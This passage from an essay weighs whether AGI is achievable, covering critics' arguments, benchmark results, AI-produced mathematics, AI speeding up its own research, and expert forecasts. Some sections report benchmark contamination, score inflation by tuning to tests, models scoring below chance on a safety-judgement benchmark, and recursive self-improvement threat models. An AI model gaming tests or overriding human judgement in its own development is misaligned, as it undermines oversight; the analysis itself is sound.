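Marcus argues that builders have mistaken a trend for a law of nature. In a Royal Society lecture in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", which ran out. He cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that the gains from scaling had already begun to fade. Kaplan's paper also states that the trend must end somewhere. However, GPT-5 is a poor test of scale, because OpenAI's figures indicate that its models of that period had barely better pretraining than GPT-4. The company had trouble lowering the loss, so GPT-5 doesn't show what a lower loss would have achieved. Marcus also spoke before the gains of 2026.

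He also objects that neural networks often fail on cases unlike those they trained on, a problem he says he first wrote about in 1998. This objection applies no matter when the trend ends. He thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. He would therefore combine neural networks with other methods, and he praises specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. Builders can answer that larger training sets leave fewer unfamiliar cases, and that a model can learn to use a calculator or a search engine. That reply works for jobs that resemble past jobs, but it is less convincing for research, or for any work in which the unfamiliar cases are the valuable ones.

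François Chollet makes a similar point about learning. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so by his measure a machine that knows a thousand skills because it has seen a billion examples of each is not very intelligent. People learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for thirty years would take in about 550 million words, while Chinchilla trained on more than 2,000 times as many tokens. Chollet has said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

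Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss, so scale does make learning somewhat more efficient. Efficiency still matters once a system can do the work if the work keeps changing. An accountant learns a new client's habits in a week from a few conversations, and a system that needed millions of examples to do the same could not take over from her, however much accounting it had already been trained on.

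Yann LeCun, who helped invent modern neural networks, has long argued that predicting text one token at a time is the wrong method. In talks, he has reasoned that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. Reasoning models often go back and correct mistakes, and many now produce long chains of reasoning that end in correct answers.

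LeCun's more lasting objection is that text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking and handling things. He wants systems that learn from video how the world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. He disputes what to train on more than whether to learn from large amounts of data, and some builders partly accept his objection. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was continuing to work on video models for robotics, although it had decided to focus mainly on the GPT series. LeCun's objection, like Bakshi's argument about bodies, is stronger if AGI must include physical work.

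### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made a more sweeping claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that a machine with human-like intelligence is possible in principle, but say they have proved that learning from data cannot produce one in practice. In their idealised setup, an engineer can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, and may use any learning method. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

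Their proof shows that solving it efficiently would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution:

1. Take a source of examples that is one of two kinds. Either some short program fits the examples perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to decide which kind it is.
2. Earlier work in complexity theory established that this problem is NP-hard, in a sense that allows for randomised methods. An efficient way to solve it would give an efficient randomised way to solve every problem in a huge class (NP) that includes many famous puzzles in scheduling and routing.
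3. Suppose an efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists. Run it on examples from the source, then test the program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the program beats chance, the source is of the first kind. If it does not, the source is of the second kind, because the method would have found a good program had there been one.
5. The method has therefore solved the hard problem efficiently. Almost no computer scientist believes that this is possible, so the method does not exist.

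A method is "efficient" here if the time it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without an efficient method, the time required grows so fast as situations get more complicated that a thousandfold increase in computation makes little difference. If the proof applied to real AI, it would defeat the builders' argument no matter how much money they raised.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. The hard problem in steps 1 and 2 allows every source of the two kinds, including sources constructed to hide their pattern. A method that solved AI-by-Learning in general would have to cope with all of these, but a builder only needs a method that copes with examples of human behaviour, which may be much easier.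 For instance, finding the shortest route through a set of towns is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if all the towns lie along one straight road.

Guerzhoy identifies two barriers to repairing the proof. First, someone would have to define "human-like" behaviour precisely enough to show that it is hard to learn. Second, the proof would have to account for the biases of any actual learning method towards some patterns over others. If a method's biases suit human language, it can learn from far fewer examples than a method with no biases. The same consideration limited the no-free-lunch theorems in Majumdar's discussion of what AGI means.

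This reply succeeds. The five steps don't rely on any facts about people, so if they showed that human behaviour is intractable to learn, they would also show that recognising cats in photographs is, and networks learned to do that long ago. Van Rooij and her co-authors could fairly respond that nobody has described the structure that is supposed to make human behaviour easy to learn, and that success with cats or grammar does not guarantee success with everything people do. Those points would leave open whether human behaviour is tractable to learn, but they would not prove that it isn't.

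## What the performance of current systems shows

Nobody needs a theorem about what machines can learn if machines have already learned it. Builders therefore often leave theory aside and point to what their systems do. Some of them make a forecast:

1. AI systems have done steadily better on tests of mental work.
2. They will go on improving.
3. A system that does well enough on such tests can do the range of mental work that people can do.
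4. Therefore AI systems will reach the human range.

Others say that a system has already reached that range. If they are right, AGI is achievable in practice, and arguments about brains or scaling laws are unnecessary. The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on tests measuring the right thing. Showing that a system is already in that range doesn't require a trend, but it does require much better evidence of what current systems can do.

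In late November 2026, the leading public models performed similarly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61. But much of the public argument about AGI concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a system can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over them. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

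P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and k sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's figures have risen very quickly:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
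| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, using METR's horizons for 80% success. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a working month (170 hours) in about 14 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in a little over two years.

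METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are almost no failures to fit the curve to, so the point where the curve falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and the results of a few long tasks can shift it greatly. The most recent value in the table is therefore only a lower bound, and it doesn't show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed.

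A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. If k is 0.9, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 3.4 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about six minutes. The last figure is rough because it comes from the far end of a fitted curve. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear goals, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model could take over any two days of a lawyer's work.

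### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

François Chollet criticizes language models for learning inefficiently, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, tests for this with ARC-AGI-3. In the test, a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

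Astra has a second score from the same day, 99.9%. AGI Society attributes the difference to the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The other harness preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, so the model keeps what it has worked out. The lower score is the right one for comparing models. The higher one may be a fairer measure of Astra's ability, depending on whether one should test a bare model or the whole system, a dispute described earlier. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which counts against the view that such systems can only learn slowly.

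FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

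Scores that jump like this exaggerate how suddenly ability grows. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out, the questions in a typical benchmark do not differ much in difficulty, even when its designers think they do. If ability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and every question in a test requires an ability between 50 and 55, scores will stay near zero for years, climb to nearly 100% within six months, and then stop moving, even though ability rises at the same rate throughout. Neither the jump nor the high score shows how close the system is to doing the harder work that the test leaves out.

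### Broken tests and remembered answers

Landgrebe and Smith think rising scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. Leading systems scored near 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's evaluators had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

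Tests that reject correct answers make models look worse than they are, while remembered solutions make them look better. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. If none of these can be solved fairly, the highest honest score is about 84%, and a model that scores higher has probably seen the answers.

A newer version, SWE-bench Pro, includes private commercial code that models are unlikely to have trained on. At its release, leading models scored roughly 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that harder tasks explain some of the gap. They cite similar problems with other tests, such as commercial models that could guess a wrong option hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to do without having seen the question. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method reliably detects whether a model has trained on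 test material.

Companies can also tune their models to a test. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. This inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equal versions will score about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

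Their criticism is a good reason to distrust high scores on old public tests. It explains ARC-AGI-3 scores less well, because ARC Prize ranks models on unpublished environments, although developers can still train on similar games. It does not explain how a system could solve a problem whose answer nobody knew.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems solved a number of such problems in 2026. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. Several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 6 October OpenAI released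 hundreds of results at once. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI reports 706 results, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports 372 papers. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Outsiders have checked some of this work much more thoroughly than the rest. In August, Anthropic announced a theorem that a research version of Claude had found after someone asked it to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's own mathematicians checked the result, and another employee worked with Claude on a formal proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

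In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The solution relied on adding a smooth outside force to the fluid, an approach that Scientific American credits to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The official problem statement allows such a force, although most experts leave it out. On 10 September AGI Society described the proof as still subject to independent scrutiny, and pointed out that an unreleased model had found it, while Astra only formalised and verified it. This matters to the claim that AGI has arrived, because abilities spread across several systems do not make one general system.

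The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he said he had discovered with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for numbers s greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Riemann proposed that all those other points lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2, which he thought very probable. Their positions determine how evenly the primes are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already proved that none of them is more than 3/8 from the line. The previous bound was 1/2.

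Alpöge did not publish a written proof. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Such a proof can go wrong in four ways, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) deals with each:

- The formal definition of the hypothesis might be faulty. Alpöge used the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had carefully vetted.
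- The code might not run to the end. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- It might prove some other theorem. Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's definition and found them identical.
- A bug in Lean might let a false proof through. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

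Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody added the conclusion as an assumption. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the checkers are separate programs and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. There is now very little reason to doubt the hypothesis.

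Human understanding of the proof is much less advanced. On 25 November a team at Anthropic used Claude to reduce it to about 76,000 lines, but cautioned that no mathematician had yet read that version through, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it by computer and has written a 265-page account of the ideas, but some steps are still missing, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that longer expositions exist, written largely by AI, and that no one had completed an independent human review by the beginning of December.

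The checks also don't establish who found the proof. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account that he started from two ideas found in a simplified setting and guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. This makes his account more believable, since he would understand those parts if he had done the work himself. But he works for Anthropic, and Häggström says the model is unreleased, so outsiders can repeat the verification but not the discovery. The account describes an expert directing a machine, which falls short of the high autonomy required by OpenAI's charter.

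### Declarations that AGI has arrived

Some people thought the question was settled well before the Riemann proof. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They said critics hold machines to standards no person meets, such as never making mistakes or being good at everything, and cited an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They are right that an intelligent being can have gaps in its abilities, but a person who can't do a job can usually learn it by doing it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in the 2025 table by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a system that can't store new memories can't learn to close its other gaps.

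Seven months later, Brockman introduced GPT-6 Astra to reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was unsettled. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said more bluntly that AGI had arrived. Both men run companies that profit if customers and investors believe this, so others have little reason to take their word for it, though the claim could still be true.

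Since neither man named a test, AGI Society checked Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do, and Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra had strong results in several areas, but nobody had tested it directly in others. ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of the best evidence, cautions that a perfect score on it does not prove AGI.

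Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who is not a programmer, writing a Pulitzer-level book, and making a Nobel-level discovery. The mathematical results of 2026 bear on at most two of the ten, the discovery and the translation of written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Hardly any human could write the book or make the discovery, so the list as a whole arguably asks for more than human-level ability. But the film and code tasks are fair demands, and a list published in advance is harder to reinterpret later than a declaration without a test.

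### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in the table by Hendrycks and colleagues, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to its successors' scores. The proof therefore adds little support to the claim that AGI has already arrived. If the method that produced it also works in other fields, it gives more support to the forecast that AGI will be built.

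In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects these methods to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because no program can score a wedding. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning about as well as any field could, since a program like Lean can score any number of attempts without making mistakes.

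The evidence from other fields is thin and mixed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, but no physicist has found one either. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgement about AI safety research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, newer models do worse than older ones on this benchmark once a shortcut is removed, and some score below chance. A model with no opinion would score at chance, so lower scores suggest disagreement with the people who wrote the answers more than inability.

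Writing is a clearer weakness. On 23 August Alpöge announced a result about six-dimensional spheres in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude, and Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, complained to Quanta Magazine that it was badly written. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that in November the journalist Kelsey Piper still found it very hard to get good prose out of models, although Dan Hendrycks called Gemini Neon great at writing. Good writing is hard to train for partly because readers disagree about prose in a way that proof-checkers do not disagree about proofs.

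Scores are also lower on tests that require a model to complete a job by operating software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores may well rise as fast as the others did, but as of September 2026 they are hard to reconcile with a machine that can do most paid mental work unaided. Even Landgrebe and Smith grant that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output, but they blame unreviewed code for high maintenance costs and for outages at Amazon in March 2026.

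## AI that does AI research, and what experts forecast

A system well short of AGI might still be useful in AI research and help people build a better system. Builders who make this argument can admit that current models write badly and learn little on the job.

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

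Good's machine is already far beyond AGI, so his argument cannot show that AGI is achievable. The version builders use today starts lower:

1. Present AI systems can do some of the work of AI research.
2. Their help speeds up the research, so better systems arrive sooner.
3. Better systems can do more of the research, which makes the next round faster still.
4. Therefore the process will eventually produce AGI, even if no present system is close.

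If this works, AGI is achievable in practice even if today's methods aren't enough, since researchers with AI assistants might find whatever idea is missing. The third step is the weak one, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and improvements may get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them.

### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback has to be. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computation needed to train a model of the same ability. Let r be the percentage by which monthly progress (the amount added to A) rises when A rises by 1%, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computation held fixed.

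If r is exactly 1, progress grows in step with A, and each doubling of A takes as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four take:

| r | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

If r is 0.5, AI still improves AI, but progress slows down. If r is 1.5, progress keeps speeding up, and the formula makes A infinite after about 41 months. A can't actually become infinite, so r would have to fall at some point, but A might grow enormously first.

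In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, r has been well below 1. AI research differs because better software also improves the AI doing the research, which adds a second term: r = s + a × b. Here s is the ordinary effect of past discoveries on new ones, a is how strongly progress responds to more capable AI, and b is how strongly capability responds to better software. If s is 0.4, the loop sustains itself only if a × b is more than 0.6.

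Two of the same researchers complain in a 2026 note for METR that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback at all, feedback strong enough to cause ever-faster growth, or AI that improves itself with no human help. Under the first meaning, someone could truthfully announce recursive self-improvement when r is 0.5, which is too low for ever-faster growth.

### Bottlenecks

If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes the coding ten times faster, a ten-hour job takes five and a half hours. Even instant coding would not get it below five. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began producing so much code that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

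A shortage of computation is harder to get around, because researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computation on experiments and the other 10% on final training runs. Adding AI researchers doesn't increase the number of experiments the available chips can run. The AI researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from each one, but an attempt to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra computation was inconclusive.

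Some evidence also suggests that algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is software quality and T is training computation. Once A exceeds T, better software adds nothing without more training computation. Other improvements have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its speed. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips, but this loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software.

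Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because current agents mostly take the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model fastest, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a version from late in the contest and a budget of up to $10,000, and they added only small gains. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% speedup.

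The loop could also succeed without leading to AGI. AI might become very good at the tasks that speed up its own training, such as optimising code against a clear score, but improve much less at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow system might still help bring about AGI indirectly, for instance by discovering a method that lets models learn efficiently on the job.

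### Evidence from the AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. The evidence has to come from inside AI companies, which have an interest in what it shows.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and none of the work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the result.

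On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers evidently find the agents worth using, but spending doesn't measure research output. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher, as opposed to an intern, by March 2028.

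Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and the authors may have judged a machine's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that would matter most if AGI needs a new idea.

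Anthropic has more favourable evidence about judgement. It compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. But choosing the next step in someone else's project, as Claude did here, is easier than deciding which project is worth doing.

Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index and assumed that research effort and software efficiency had both tripled each year, so efficiency grew in proportion to effort. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. On those assumptions, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

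Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff said that Claude had made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required them to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

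The result is sensitive to the calculation's assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold each year. If it does, and research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which 9% would exceed. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff productivity overstates the gain to research as a whole, which also depends on computation. The evidence leans slightly against a self-sustaining loop over that period.

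### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Two months later METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far. Between August and October 2026 its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure might be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

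The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models reduces it to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Readers also have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. In the same statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

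In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Such caution is reasonable, since Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI tools of the time made experienced programmers slower.

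A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. If a better assistant makes every researcher twice as fast, progress can double and then stay at the new rate. Anthropic's computation also kept growing during the period, whereas r describes what would happen if that growth stopped. METR saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress in the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. METR's finding does support the first two steps of the builders' argument, at least for tasks with clear answers. The third step needs evidence from several rounds, and METR has measured roughly one.

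### What experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not cover other routes to AGI, and the survey predates the mathematical results of 2026.

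In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports the results. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply produced a 50% date of 2116.

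An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for every occupation is 69 years later. This may be because "every task" and "every occupation" bring different examples to mind, and few people have a settled opinion on either question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, explain that full automation of labour requires deployment as well as ability, but this is a less likely reason for the gap because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

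Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a given number of years. The second wording produced later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using a definition closer to mental labour: AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median date among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) was 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives before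 2100, an expert who held both median views would give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

People at AI companies tend to expect faster progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Clark has better information than most survey respondents, but he also has more to gain if people believe him.

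### How earlier forecasts fared

Vernor Vinge recalls in *Technological Singularity* that I. J. Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. More recent forecasters have often erred in the other direction, predicting dates that were too late. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The date for every occupation moved 48 years closer.

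Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research have also started to look too slow. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective computation (which counts better software as well as more chips) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a doubling within about a year, uses a different measure but is much of the way to a tripling. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

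None of this gives forecasters a track record on AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still be right in their forecasts for 2050 if the work that benchmarks leave out proves to be the hard part.

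## From machines for manual labour to machines for mental labour

Many builders make the case for AGI by comparing it to the steam engine. In the industrial age, machines took over much manual labour, which made later generations far richer. They argue that machines should now do the same for mental labour, such as calculating, making decisions, designing and writing. The comparison is about two centuries old, and some of the people who made it meant it as a warning.

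### From Babbage to Sequoia

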